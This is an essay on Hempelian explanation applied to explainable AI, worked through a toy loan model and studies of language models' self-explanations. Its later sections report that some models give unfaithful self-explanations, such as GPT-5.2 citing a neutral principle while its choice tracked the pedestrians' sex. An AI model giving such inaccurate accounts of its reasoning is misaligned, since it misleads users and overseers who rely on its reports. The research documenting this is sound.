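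Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights. Many different settings of a deep network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Statisticians call a model "non-identifiable" if no amount of data would single out one setting. Páez concludes that we cannot know which of the equivalent models produced a given output, so we cannot write a true explanation of it.

The loan system is non-identifiable in this way. If the bank doubled all the weights and the threshold, the system would approve and refuse exactly the same people, so someone who saw only the decisions, even all 16, could not tell which version the bank was using. The bank can find out by opening the file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it strange that researchers know a neural network's weights exactly and can repeat any experiment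 perfectly, as if a physicist could see and move every atom, yet do not understand the system.

So non-identifiability is an obstacle only for outsiders who must infer from data what they cannot read from storage, such as Ana, or a bank that pays to use a language model whose developer keeps the weights secret. It makes an explanation harder for them to confirm. But Hempel distinguished a true explanation from a well-confirmed one, and a premise that Ana cannot check may still be true.

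A further worry is that the same input might not always lead to the same output. Páez raises this about laws that link a bank's features directly to decisions, but he grants that a trained model does not behave randomly. Once the weights are fixed, the loan system will refuse Carla every time she applies with the same answers. Language models are a partial exception, because the software that runs them usually picks each word partly at random. A strict deduction of their output would have to include the random numbers among the antecedent conditions.

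Páez's remaining objection is that nobody can make sense of the path from input to output. In a neural network, unlike in a simple weighted sum, the effect of one input depends on the others. The loan system's threshold creates the same dependence on a small scale, since long employment makes a difference only for people with sufficient income and high debt. This is easy to see with four features, but not with millions of units in many layers.

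Erasmus and colleagues do not dispute any of this, but they classify it as a failure of understanding, not of explanation. Their argument does show that a network's output can satisfy Hempel's conditions if we accept the rule for computing it as a law. But Hempel wanted a deduction because it shows that the event was to be expected, and nobody comes to expect an event by reading a derivation with a billion terms. A computer could work through the derivation, but that would just be running the network again. Such a replay is useful to an auditor because it can confirm that the system the bank declared produced the decision, but it would tell Carla only that the system refuses her, which she already knew.

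Some researchers want "explainable" to require more. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires that one can break a model into parts, explain each part and combine the explanations. Dense neural networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, fail because there is no tractable way to divide them up. Extremely large regression models also fail, even though each of their terms may be simple. The paper acknowledges using "tractable" loosely, but its standard explains why the derivation for the loan unit is helpful and the one for the mammogram network isn't.

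### Few premises and many conclusions

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that networks are explainable in the DN sense but notes that there are other senses of explanation. On Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. The mammogram network unifies poorly because its derivations need a huge number of weights as premises and yield only classifications of breast tissue. Joining all the weights with "and" would produce a single premise, but Prasetya dismisses this as a logical game. He concludes that the indefeasibility thesis is false on Kitcher's account, because complexity reduces unification.

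Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answer in *Interpretability and Unification* that a derivation from a less unifying set of arguments is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. They add that unification is a property of whole theories, and that AI research has some unification. For instance, the design behind the mammogram network can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

The first answer weakens Kitcher's account too much. He used the demand for unification to exclude valid arguments that fail to explain, such as the deduction of a flagpole's height from its shadow. If arguments from less unifying sets also count as explanations, so does the flagpole argument. The second answer is true but doesn't help explain an individual decision, because the fact that many networks share a design does not explain why one of them put a particular image in a particular category.

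*Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* (2020) argues that unificationism fails to connect explanation with understanding in any interesting way. Still, Prasetya has identified something that the DN conditions miss. The bank could explain Carla's refusal with the loan rule or with a 16-line table that gives the same result for every applicant. The rule is the better explanation because it accounts for her refusal and Ben's approval by a single condition, while the table lists them on unrelated lines. For someone who cannot follow a long derivation, the number of premises matters at least as much as whether they entail the conclusion.

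### Simpler models that stand in for the network

Surrogate models are an attempt to reduce the number of premises. A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum, fitted to imitate a complex one. Usually, someone feeds many inputs to the complex model, records its outputs and adjusts the simple model to match them as closely as possible. Some surrogates imitate the whole model, but LIME builds one that only has to be accurate for inputs similar to the one in question.

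A surrogate for the loan system might be "the system approves an application if and only if income is sufficient". This rule is easy to remember and agrees with the system on 14 of the 16 inputs (87.5%). It is wrong for the two inputs with sufficient income, high debt and short employment, one of which is Carla's. As a premise in a DN explanation, the rule is false, and it wrongly implies that the system approved her.

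The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a simple stand-in for a complex model cannot be completely faithful to it. "Explanations must be wrong", she wrote in a passage that Páez quotes. If the stand-in were completely faithful, it would be equal to the original, and nobody would need the original. As logic, this goes slightly too far. The written loan rule and the unit with its four weights agree on every input although they work differently, so a simple stand-in can be right about every decision. But Rudin's practical point holds, because a bank that found such a stand-in could use it instead of the network. If the bank has a good reason to keep the complex model, the two presumably disagree somewhere.

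One of Páez's own examples supports her. He describes a short list of if-then rules that estimated a patient's risk of stroke about as well as some much more complex models. Researchers derived the list from medical data, not from another model's outputs, so it is not really a surrogate, and a hospital could use it to make the predictions.

Páez accepts that surrogates are false and thinks explainable AI should give up the truth condition. He borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Scientists learn much from idealised models, and he argues that a surrogate gives people understanding if they can use it successfully, for instance to work out what would change a decision. Räz, by contrast, considers the lack of truth a threat to the objectivity of explanations, though one that people cannot entirely avoid.

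Hempel's approximate explanation of Galileo's law is a partial precedent, but there Newton's theory implies how large the error is. An agreement rate of 87.5% is only an average and doesn't show which applicants the surrogate gets wrong. Applicants are also either refused or not, so the surrogate's result for any one of them can't be approximately right. A manager who wants a rough idea of what improves an applicant's chances may find the surrogate accurate enough. But it is false in Carla's case, and if she relied on it she would think the bank had made a mistake.

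LIME's surrogates are narrower, but Páez notes that the results can change when someone repeats the procedure on the same input. If debt is ranked as the most influential feature in one run and employment in the next, at most one of those results is right.

Half of the loan surrogate, the rule that the system refuses every application with insufficient income, has no exceptions and is enough to deduce that Ana's application was refused. A bank could keep this rule and drop the other half. Some methods compute such guaranteed rules directly from a classifier, though this takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

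### Regularities inside the network

A surrogate could match all of a network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network reaches them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find those steps by studying and altering a network's internal workings. If they find a regularity that holds across inputs, it might serve as a law.

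*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives a good example involving CLIP, a network trained to match images with the text that accompanies them on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not revealed this weakness. A method like LIME might have identified the label as the decisive part of the image, but not explained why a label outweighs an apple. Researchers then examined the network's internal units and found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

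If we take this regularity as a premise, the mistake is no longer surprising, and we can make predictions about images nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook ask us to imagine a similar system scanning for weapons at an airport, where it would be important to know in advance that a written label might fool it. The premise can be stated in one sentence and used by someone who knows nothing about the weights.

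The generalization about labels is not a law in Hempel's strict sense, because it doesn't specify how large or legible the label must be. "A hard enough knock tips over the bottle" is imprecise in the same way. Researchers could make the generalization more precise by experiment, or treat it as a statistical law. It is also harder to verify than a statement of the weights, which researchers can read directly. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same kind of network on the same task. Each team gave a seemingly valid account of the network's mechanism, but the two accounts were inconsistent, so at least one must fail the truth condition.

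The companion paper lists lawfulness among the virtues of a good explanation and finds little of it in the field. Researchers often describe circuits, groups of connected units that together perform some task. But there are few general principles about which circuits a network will develop or how they relate to one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare much of this work to naming the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved. They hope for laws that hold across many networks, like those of physics. Explaining one decision requires less, since a regularity that holds for all inputs to a single network would do, but wider laws would be easier to test and would spare researchers from starting again with each new model. (One can also ask a language model to state the principle behind its answers, but such a statement needs testing like any other hypothesis.)

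The most promising method in their comparison is the "compact proof", which turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network meets a certain standard of performance. The crudest proof runs the network on every possible input. A good explanation allows a shorter proof, so the proof's length measures how much the explanation helps.

One could prove that the loan system never approves an applicant with insufficient income by running it on all eight inputs of that kind. The weights allow a shorter proof, because an applicant without sufficient income can score at most 1, from long employment, and approval requires 2. Ana could check this proof in a few seconds, and unlike the surrogate, it guarantees the result. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025, nobody knew how to obtain informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

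## Explanation as prediction with the outcome known

If Ana's brother has proved that the loan system never approves an applicant with insufficient income, he can use the result to predict her refusal before she applies or to explain it after she hears back. The argument has the same premises and conclusion in both cases.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that DN explanations in general have the form of predictions whose outcome is already known. They described the difference between explaining and predicting as "of a pragmatic character", meaning that it depends on what people know and when they know it. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had taken account of its premises in time could have predicted the event. Philosophers call this view the symmetry thesis.

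Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanations are important because of this potential for prediction, which lets people anticipate new events and to some extent control them. Hempel later gave the example of a lift pump, which will not raise water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well. This limit intrigued Galileo, and his pupil Torricelli explained it by the weight of the air. Air presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the empty pipe until the column of water balances the pressure. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the same air should support a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet high, and Torricelli confirmed this by experiment. There is also less air above a mountain than above a valley, so the column should be shorter at the top, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a mercury barometer up the Puy de Dôme. By contrast,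 a critic who attributes the oddities of an artist's work to a neurosis could hardly have predicted those oddities from the neurosis. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that such an account at best points out a correlation worth investigating.

Early objections led Hempel to state the thesis more carefully. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that an astronomer who answers "Why will the sun rise tomorrow?" is explaining and predicting at once, so an explanation need not concern the past. Hempel agreed, and wrote that in an explanation we take the event as given and look for premises, while in a prediction we take the premises as given and draw a conclusion about a later event.

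Nicholas Rescher objected that the laws of nature might allow inferences about the future but not about the past. Hempel replied with a toy world, a screen that shows one color each second. Blue is always followed by green, green by yellow, red by yellow, and yellow by red. If the screen is yellow in the third second, the first two colors could have been blue and green or yellow and red, so the laws don't let us reconstruct the past. But if we learn that the screen began blue, we can explain the yellow by going from blue to green to yellow, and we could have predicted it by the same steps. Rescher had confused explaining an event with inferring what came before it.

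Explanation and prediction still differ in practice. To predict where Mars will be next year, astronomers need the premise that no unexpected comet will hit it in the meantime. Ana's brother also needs a premise, that the bank won't change its software before Tuesday. On Monday he has to assume this, but by Wednesday he can check it.

In 1965 Hempel divided the symmetry thesis into two claims:

- **(a)** Every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.
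- **(b)** Every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

He defended the first and left the second open.

### Predictions that do not explain

The best-known argument against (b) concerns a barometer. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading of a working barometer drops sharply. If the reading dropped sharply this morning, we can deduce that there will be a storm. The deduction meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the drop doesn't explain the storm, because changes in the atmosphere cause both. Salmon adds the example of mariners before Newton, who could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but had no idea why the tides rose and fell.

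Similarly, suppose the bank's software turns an applicant's file grey whenever it refuses a loan, and sends a refusal letter an hour later. A clerk who sees that Carla's file is grey can predict that she will get the letter, but the color of her file is not the reason she gets it.

Hempel's own example was measles. Small whitish spots called Koplik spots appear inside a patient's cheeks before the other symptoms. If these spots are always followed by the rest of the disease, a doctor can deduce that a child who has them will develop a fever. But we wouldn't say the child has a fever because of the spots.

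Hempel suggested that we might be reluctant because we doubt that the generalization is a law. Perhaps a doctor could inject a little measles virus into the cheek and produce the spots without the disease. The generalization would then still be reliable enough for predictions, because such injections are rare, but it would not be a law.

This reply may be correct about measles, but it doesn't seem to identify what is wrong with the explanation. If researchers showed that the spots could never appear without the disease, doctors would trust them more as a sign of it, but would have no more reason to say that the spots explain the fever.

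Some philosophers have tried to defend (b). Lee (1979), in *A critical analysis of the thesis of the symmetry between explanation and prediction*, argues that the barometer is not a counterexample once we properly understand the explanatory power of "indicator laws", such as the one that links the reading to the storm. We could perhaps use "explain" broadly enough to include these laws, but then we would need another word for what Newton added to the mariners' knowledge of the tides.

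A different argument against (b) is that some predictions use no laws. Salmon imagines that he has eaten many figs from one tree, found them all tasteless, and warned a friend that the next one will be tasteless too. His prediction is reasonable, but the earlier figs don't explain why the next one has no taste. Similarly, statisticians can predict next month's traffic deaths from past totals, but those totals don't explain why the deaths happen.

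Hempel left (b) open because theorists disagreed about how predictions from samples work. In Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction, logic alone determines how probable a prediction is, given a sample, so no law is necessary. Other theorists accept the prediction only if the cases are like random draws from a population with stable statistical characteristics. That assumption is a statistical law, and Hempel thought the prediction would then be an incompletely stated explanation. Even if this answers the fig example, it doesn't answer the barometer example, where the law is already among the premises, so (b) looks false.

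### Explanations that could not have predicted

Claim (a) is almost trivial for DN explanations. If the premises entail the event, anyone who had known them earlier could have inferred it. Sometimes the premises don't come before what they explain, as when a pendulum's length explains how long it takes to swing, so Salmon suggests reading "prediction" as any inference from the known to the unknown. Hempel also defended a stronger principle than (a), which applies to explanations that use statistical laws as well. He held that any acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must show that the event was to be expected, with certainty or at least with reasonable probability.

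Michael Scriven thought that the case of paresis, a late form of syphilis, refutes this principle. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and if a patient develops it, doctors explain it by his syphilis. Yet according to Salmon, only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop it. A doctor who knew only that the patient had untreated syphilis should have predicted that he would not get paresis.

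Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis, even though it is necessary for it, because paresis so rarely follows syphilis. Similarly, only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won first prize.

The reply works against the view that syphilis fully explains why this patient became ill, because it doesn't explain why he developed paresis when most other patients with untreated syphilis did not. But it seems to explain why he developed paresis when his healthy brother didn't, and the ticket explains equally well why the man won when his neighbor, who had no ticket, didn't. Salmon finds the paresis case "quite telling" against the principle about statistical explanations, but thinks a counterexample to (a) is impossible for DN explanations. That seems right, and some later accounts of statistical explanation dropped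 the requirement of high probability.

Another objection, made by both Scriven and Stephen Toulmin, is that Darwin's theory explains the origin of species although nobody could have used it to predict the appearance of one. In reply, Hempel distinguished the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story describes what happened, such as when dinosaurs appeared and when they died out, without explaining it. The theory doesn't explain why dinosaurs with their particular features appeared. It might help to explain why they died out, but only with many further hypotheses about their environment and the species they competed with. If biologists had hypotheses specific enough to make the extinction probable, someone with the same information beforehand could have predicted it with the same probability.

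Hempel replied convincingly that people overestimate how much evolutionary theory explains in detail. We can't predict new species, but we also can't say exactly why the existing ones turned out as they did. It is harder for him to account for cases where biologists do seem to have an explanation and it includes something improbable, such as a rare mutation that happened to be useful. Salmon regards evolutionary theory as statistical, so he thinks Scriven's argument leaves (a) intact for DN explanations but poses a serious problem for the account of statistical explanation that Hempel published a few years later.

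### When the outcome is the main evidence

Scriven also described cases in which only the event itself shows that its cause was strong enough to produce it, so nobody could have used the explanation to predict the event. A man kills his unfaithful wife, and we explain it by his intense jealousy. His friends might have known that he was jealous, but only the murder shows that he was jealous enough to kill. In another example, a bridge collapses, and only an excessive load, external damage or metal fatigue could have caused this. Investigators rule out the first two and find signs of fatigue, but only the collapse shows that the fatigue was bad enough to bring the bridge down.

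Hempel answered that (a) is a conditional claim. Someone who had known beforehand how weak the metal was could have predicted the collapse. Nobody knew, but that doesn't make the claim false. Scriven also didn't show that any law of logic or nature prevented engineers from finding out, and with better instruments they might have done so in time.

This reply succeeds, and it led Hempel to describe a common type of explanation, which he called self-evidencing. In a self-evidencing explanation, the event to be explained is an indispensable part of the only evidence for one of the premises. For example, astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of hydrogen, helium and calcium in its atmosphere, which absorb light at those wavelengths. The dark lines may be their only evidence that the star contains these elements.

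Hempel argued that this explanation isn't circular, even though we accept the premise about the elements only because of the lines. It would be circular to use the argument to prove that the lines exist, but someone who asks why they are there already accepts that they are. The explanation also doesn't cite the lines as a reason for themselves, because they aren't among its premises.

Suppose a consumer adviser knows the loan rule and Carla's income and debt, but not how long she has been in her job. Her income is sufficient and her debt is high. When the system refuses Carla, the adviser can infer that she has been employed for less than two years, since the system would otherwise have approved her. The adviser can then explain the refusal by her high debt and short employment. The refusal is the adviser's only evidence of her short employment, but it is conclusive given the rule, and Carla's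 employer could confirm when she started.

The evidence may also be weaker. If the adviser knows only the rule and that the system refused Ana, her input could be any of ten, eight of which have insufficient income. If all 16 inputs were equally likely to begin with, the refusal raises the probability that her income is insufficient from 50% to 80%, so an explanation that cites her income is a good guess.

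In both cases, the adviser relies on a rule established independently of the refusal. The explanation by jealousy has no such support. If the man had spared his wife, we could have said that his jealousy was not intense enough, so the explanation would fit whatever he did.

Hempel used an example about skin cancer to clarify the paresis case in terms of self-evidencing explanations. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer in some people but not in most. Suppose that some people are sensitive to this radiation, and that it is a law that all of them develop skin cancer when exposed to enough of it. If a patient is exposed and develops cancer, that is evidence that the patient is sensitive. The law, the sensitivity and the exposure together then entail the cancer. The doctor could not predict the cancer because there was no evidence of the sensitivity before the patient became ill.

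If "radiation-sensitive" only means "develops cancer when exposed", the law is true by definition and the explanation is empty. Hempel noted that researchers might find another test for sensitivity, and then they could identify sensitive people in advance. Until they do, we have little reason to believe the explanation, because there might be no such trait, and which exposed people become ill might be a matter of chance.

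The demand for potential prediction is most useful against explanations that people make up afterwards. We can ask which premise would have allowed us to predict the event, and how anyone could have established that premise without waiting for the event. Telling Ana that she was "not the right fit" fails this test if the only sign of a poor fit is a refusal. An explanation that cites her income and the rule passes it, because anyone with her file could have worked out the refusal before the system produced it. (Some experiments now score explanations of AI systems by how well they help people make such predictions.)

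### Setting the outcome aside

Treating an explanation as a prediction raises a puzzle about probability. Once Ana knows that the system refused her, she assigns the refusal a probability of 1, and no explanation can raise it. If explanations work by making events more expected, it is unclear how anyone could explain an event to someone who already knows it happened.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a solution. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, he argued that we can judge an explanation only relative to what someone knows, and that its premises must raise the "belief value" of the event in a non-trivial way. In *An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs* (1990), he represented a person's beliefs by probabilities and used an operation called contraction, which means giving up a belief and adjusting the others to fit. We set aside the belief that the event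 happened, work out how probable the event would then be, and see how far the explanation raises that probability.

For Ana, it works like this:

1. She knows that the system refused her, so the refusal has probability 1.
2. She sets this belief aside. If she knows the rule but nothing about her own case, and all 16 inputs are equally likely, the probability of refusal is 10/16, or 5/8.
3. She adds that her income is insufficient. The system refuses all eight inputs of this kind, so the probability rises to 1.

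Her insufficient income therefore raises the probability of refusal by 3/8. Her northern postcode doesn't change it, since the system refuses five of the eight northern inputs. The word "non-trivial" is presumably meant to exclude answers such as "because the system refused you on a Tuesday", which would bring the probability back to 1 simply by restoring the belief she set aside.

The second step is the difficult one because Ana knows her own income. If she keeps her belief about her income and the rule, she can deduce the refusal again, so she has to give up one of them along with her belief in the refusal. If she gives up the belief about her income, her income explains the refusal. If she gives up the rule instead, she can only guess how an unfamiliar bank treats people with low incomes, and the rule is what makes the refusal certain.

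This dependence on the listener may be an advantage of the account. A clerk who knows the rule and asks why the system refused Ana wants to hear about her income. Ana knows what she earns but may never have seen the rule. The same complete argument explains the refusal to both, but each lacks a different part of it. Hempel's own account does not depend on the listener in this way, at least for DN explanations.

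However, the account needs a way to decide which beliefs to give up. For causal claims, Gärdenfors suggested leaving all beliefs about events before the cause unchanged. If Ana similarly left her beliefs about what preceded the refusal unchanged when setting the refusal aside, she would keep her belief that her income was insufficient, and so would always have to give up her belief in the system's rule. Gärdenfors acknowledged that his analyses reduce the problems of explanation and causation to the problem of identifying the right contractions, "hopefully in a non-circular way".

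Raising an event's probability is also a much weaker requirement than making the event probable. Suppose one person in 1,000 develops paresis. Learning that a patient has untreated syphilis raises the probability from 0.1% to about 25%. On Gärdenfors's account, the syphilis can explain the paresis, although a doctor who knew of the infection should still have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

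### Measuring explanatory power

If explanations raise probabilities, it is natural to ask by how much. Hempel and Oppenheim had already defined the explanatory power of a theory in the last part of their 1948 paper, for a simple formal language. Philosophers have since proposed several measures based on probability. One of the best known is due to Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger, who published it in 2011. If C is the explanans and E the explanandum, the explanatory power of C is

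```
P(C given E) − P(C given not-E)
-------------------------------
P(C given E) + P(C given not-E)
```

The result is 1 if C guarantees E, 0 if C makes no difference to E, and −1 if C rules out E. Eight of the ten inputs that the loan system refuses have insufficient income, and none of the six that it approves do. The explanatory power of insufficient income is therefore (0.8 − 0)/(0.8 + 0) = 1.

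It may seem odd that the formula starts from the outcome and asks how probable the explanans is. But it is equivalent to one that uses only the two probabilities from Gärdenfors's test:

```
        P(E given C) − P(E)
------------------------------------
P(E given C) + P(E) − 2 × P(E given C) × P(E)
```

With P(E) = 5/8 and P(E given C) = 1, the numerator and the denominator are both 3/8, so the result is again 1. Here are the scores for each of the four facts about Ana:

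| Fact about Ana | Probability of refusal given this fact | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|
| income insufficient | 1 | 1 |
| debt high | 3/4 | 2/7, or about 0.29 |
| employed less than two years | 3/4 | 2/7, or about 0.29 |
| postcode in the north | 5/8 | 0 |

High debt and short employment have low scores on their own, but together they guarantee a refusal, so the pair scores 1. A bank that reported only the separate scores would make these two facts look less important than they are.

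The measure also gives the highest score, 1, to any fact that guarantees the outcome, however likely the outcome already was. If a bank refused 99% of all inputs, a fact that raised the probability of refusal to 100% would score 1, although refusals there need little explaining. If we measured the difference between the two probabilities instead, the score would be only 0.01. Which measure is better depends on whether we care more about how close the explanation comes to certainty or how much surprise it removes.

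Neither number can settle the argument between Scriven and Hempel. With the figures above, untreated syphilis scores about 0.99 as an explanation of paresis, which seems to favor Scriven. But if one person in 250 buys a sweepstakes ticket, having a ticket also scores about 0.99 as an explanation of winning. Under a strict law about barometers and storms, the falling barometer scores 1 as an explanation of the storm. The measure shows how strongly a premise supports an outcome, so it is useful for comparing explanations we already accept, but not for deciding whether something is an explanation.

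### Accurate predictions from opaque models

Machine learning has made the gap between prediction and explanation a practical problem for scientists. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, discuss AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had struggled with this problem for decades. In an international competition, AlphaFold2's predictions overlapped with experimentally determined shapes by about 90% on average. But Greg Bowman, who directs the simulation project Folding@home, objected that AlphaFold2 doesn't explain how proteins fold. Boge and colleagues add that the network's success also needs explaining.

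These are requests to explain two different things. One is that AlphaFold2 produced this shape as its output. The network's weights and the amino acid sequence entail this, so on the view of Erasmus and colleagues we already have an explanation, though almost nobody could follow it. The other is that the protein has this shape. To infer this, we need a further premise, that the network's outputs are usually close to the real shapes. This premise is general and well supported, and it allows predictions about proteins that nobody has measured. But the output does not influence how the protein folds, just as a barometer reading does not influence the weather.

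Boge and colleagues leave open the possibility that the network's internal activity represents the folding process in some way. If researchers found this representation, they could turn it into a claim about proteins and test it, and that claim might explain the shapes. But people often don't know how such a network works or what it has learned. In one of the papers that Boge and colleagues introduce, Srećković, Berber and Filipović suggest that science could split into research that only predicts, with methods like machine learning, and research that still looks for explanations.

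A bank faces the same gap if it replaces the loan rule with an accurate but opaque model of who repays. Suppose the model rates Ana as a bad risk, another lender gives her a loan anyway, and she falls behind on the payments. The model's weights and her data can explain the rating, but she might have fallen behind because she lost her job, and the model had no data about that.

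## Testing an explanation by the predictions it allows

Hempel and Oppenheim wanted explanations whose premises would have let someone predict the event being explained. Researchers in explainable AI have turned this demand into an experiment in which they explain one of a system's outputs to a person or another AI model, then count how many of the system's other outputs the recipient can predict. They call what they measure simulatability.

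The symmetry thesis is about predicting the event that the explanation explains. These experiments involve predicting other events, so they mainly test the law. Suppose the bank explains its refusal of Ana's application by the law that its system refuses every application with insufficient income. This law implies that the system will also refuse other applicants with insufficient income, and anyone who can run the system can check whether it does.

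### Scoring an explanation of Ana's refusal

The experiment has two main versions. In forward simulation, a predictor studies some inputs with the system's outputs and explanations of those outputs, then predicts the outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees one input, its output and an explanation, then predicts what the system would do with altered versions of that input. For example, the predictor might have to predict what the system would have done if Ana's debt had been low. The predictor shouldn't see an explanation of the output being predicted, because an explanation that begins "we refused her because..." reveals that output.

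Accuracy alone is a poor measure, since someone who knows that a bank refuses most people can do fairly well by always guessing "refused". Researchers therefore compare predictions made with the explanation to predictions made without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also take into account how much room there was for improvement. They call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

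```
accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation
--------------------------------------------------------
          1 − accuracy without explanation
```

The gain is 1 if the explanation eliminates every error, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the predictions worse.

If we leave out the postcode, the loan table has eight rows, so Ana has seven neighbors. The system refuses four of them. Suppose that a predictor who has no explanation always guesses "refused". Here is how three explanations of Ana's refusal would do:

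| What the predictor believes | Correct out of 7 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the rule, so always guesses "refused" | 4 | (baseline) |
| the system refuses exactly those with insufficient income | 6 | 2/3 |
| the system refuses exactly those with high debt and short employment | 4 | 0 |
| the full loan rule | 7 | 1 |

With the income explanation, the predictor is wrong only about Carla, so the gain is (6/7 − 4/7)/(1 − 4/7) = 2/3. With the explanation that cites debt and employment, the predictor does no better than guessing, even though high debt and short employment do guarantee a refusal and Ana has both. The predictor wrongly treated them as the only grounds for refusal, and so expected approvals for three people whose incomes are insufficient.

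The scores also depend on which neighbors we choose. The system refuses all three people who differ from Ana in a single answer, so guessing "refused" is always right for them and no explanation can improve on it. If we also include those who differ in two answers, there are six neighbors, and the gain from the income explanation is 1/2 instead of 2/3.

A bad choice of neighbors can also hide the fact that an explanation is false. Suppose the bank told Ana that it refuses everyone from the north and nobody else. If her seven neighbors are all northerners like her, a predictor who believes this guesses "refused" every time and has a gain of 0, so the explanation looks useless but harmless. If we add the eight possible applicants from elsewhere, the predictor gets only 7 of 15 right, compared with 9 for someone who always guesses "refused", so the gain is −1/3.

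### Language models that explain their own answers

A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Many earlier tests of faithfulness planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Mayne and colleagues point out that such tests stop working as models improve, because the hints no longer mislead better models. A test based on prediction keeps working as long as a model gives different answers to different inputs.

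Mayne and colleagues turned entries from public datasets into short English descriptions and asked 18 language models a question about each, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The seven datasets covered three medical conditions, income, staff turnover, the results of a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model answered the question, explained its answer, and also answered a second question about a similar case. For most of the datasets, the similar case was a real one that differed from the first in at most two features. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions. Five other models, the predictors, tried to guess the second answer with and without the explanation of the first.

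The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 35%. Across models, the gain ranged from 11% for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family to 37% for one of Google's small Gemma 3 models. Larger models' explanations helped more within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations were so misleading that its gain was −30%.

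Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because language models pick their words partly at random. For one Qwen model, Mayne and colleagues calculated that even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness was not the main cause of the errors.

Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong in about 6% to 15% of cases despite having the explanation. (This presumably includes some questions that they would have gotten wrong anyway.) In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". We can write this as a DN explanation:

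- **L:** If the same number of people die either way, GPT-5.2 takes no active measures.
- **C:** Four men die if the car continues straight, and four women die if it swerves.
- **E:** GPT-5.2 has the car continue straight.

The deduction is valid and requires the law L, which anyone can test by giving GPT-5.2 another dilemma. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, so that continuing straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. L is therefore false, and the argument is only a potential explanation in Hempel's sense. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

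Both of GPT-5.2's answers fit the law that it spares the women when the numbers are equal, though two answers are not much evidence for this. The principle of not taking active measures might still be a decent justification for staying on course, but someone who read it as an explanation would not know that the sex of the pedestrians mattered.

Most of the misleading explanations don't seem to conceal a bias like this. In the income dataset, they were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. Among the breast cancer patients, they were 1.8 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble putting their reasoning into words.

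The researchers also tested whether a model knows something about itself that outsiders don't. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The second question described someone with more education who had been there longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer when they saw its own explanation, but none did when they saw Claude's.

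This is good evidence for some self-knowledge, but explanations from other companies' models also worked surprisingly well. The gain for the GPT-5 models was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the others. Nearly nine-tenths of the benefit could therefore come from a model that had only the answer and a sense of how one might argue for it. The other models' explanations may still be true, since models trained on similar text may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But most of the gain is not evidence that a model can observe its own reasoning.

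### People as predictors

The predictors in that study were all language models, but a bank's explanations are for people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, recruited 28 volunteers to predict the answers of a "robot", which was really GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The yes-or-no questions required some general knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". Participants saw the robot's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

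The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Such a large rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations to decide when to trust a system.

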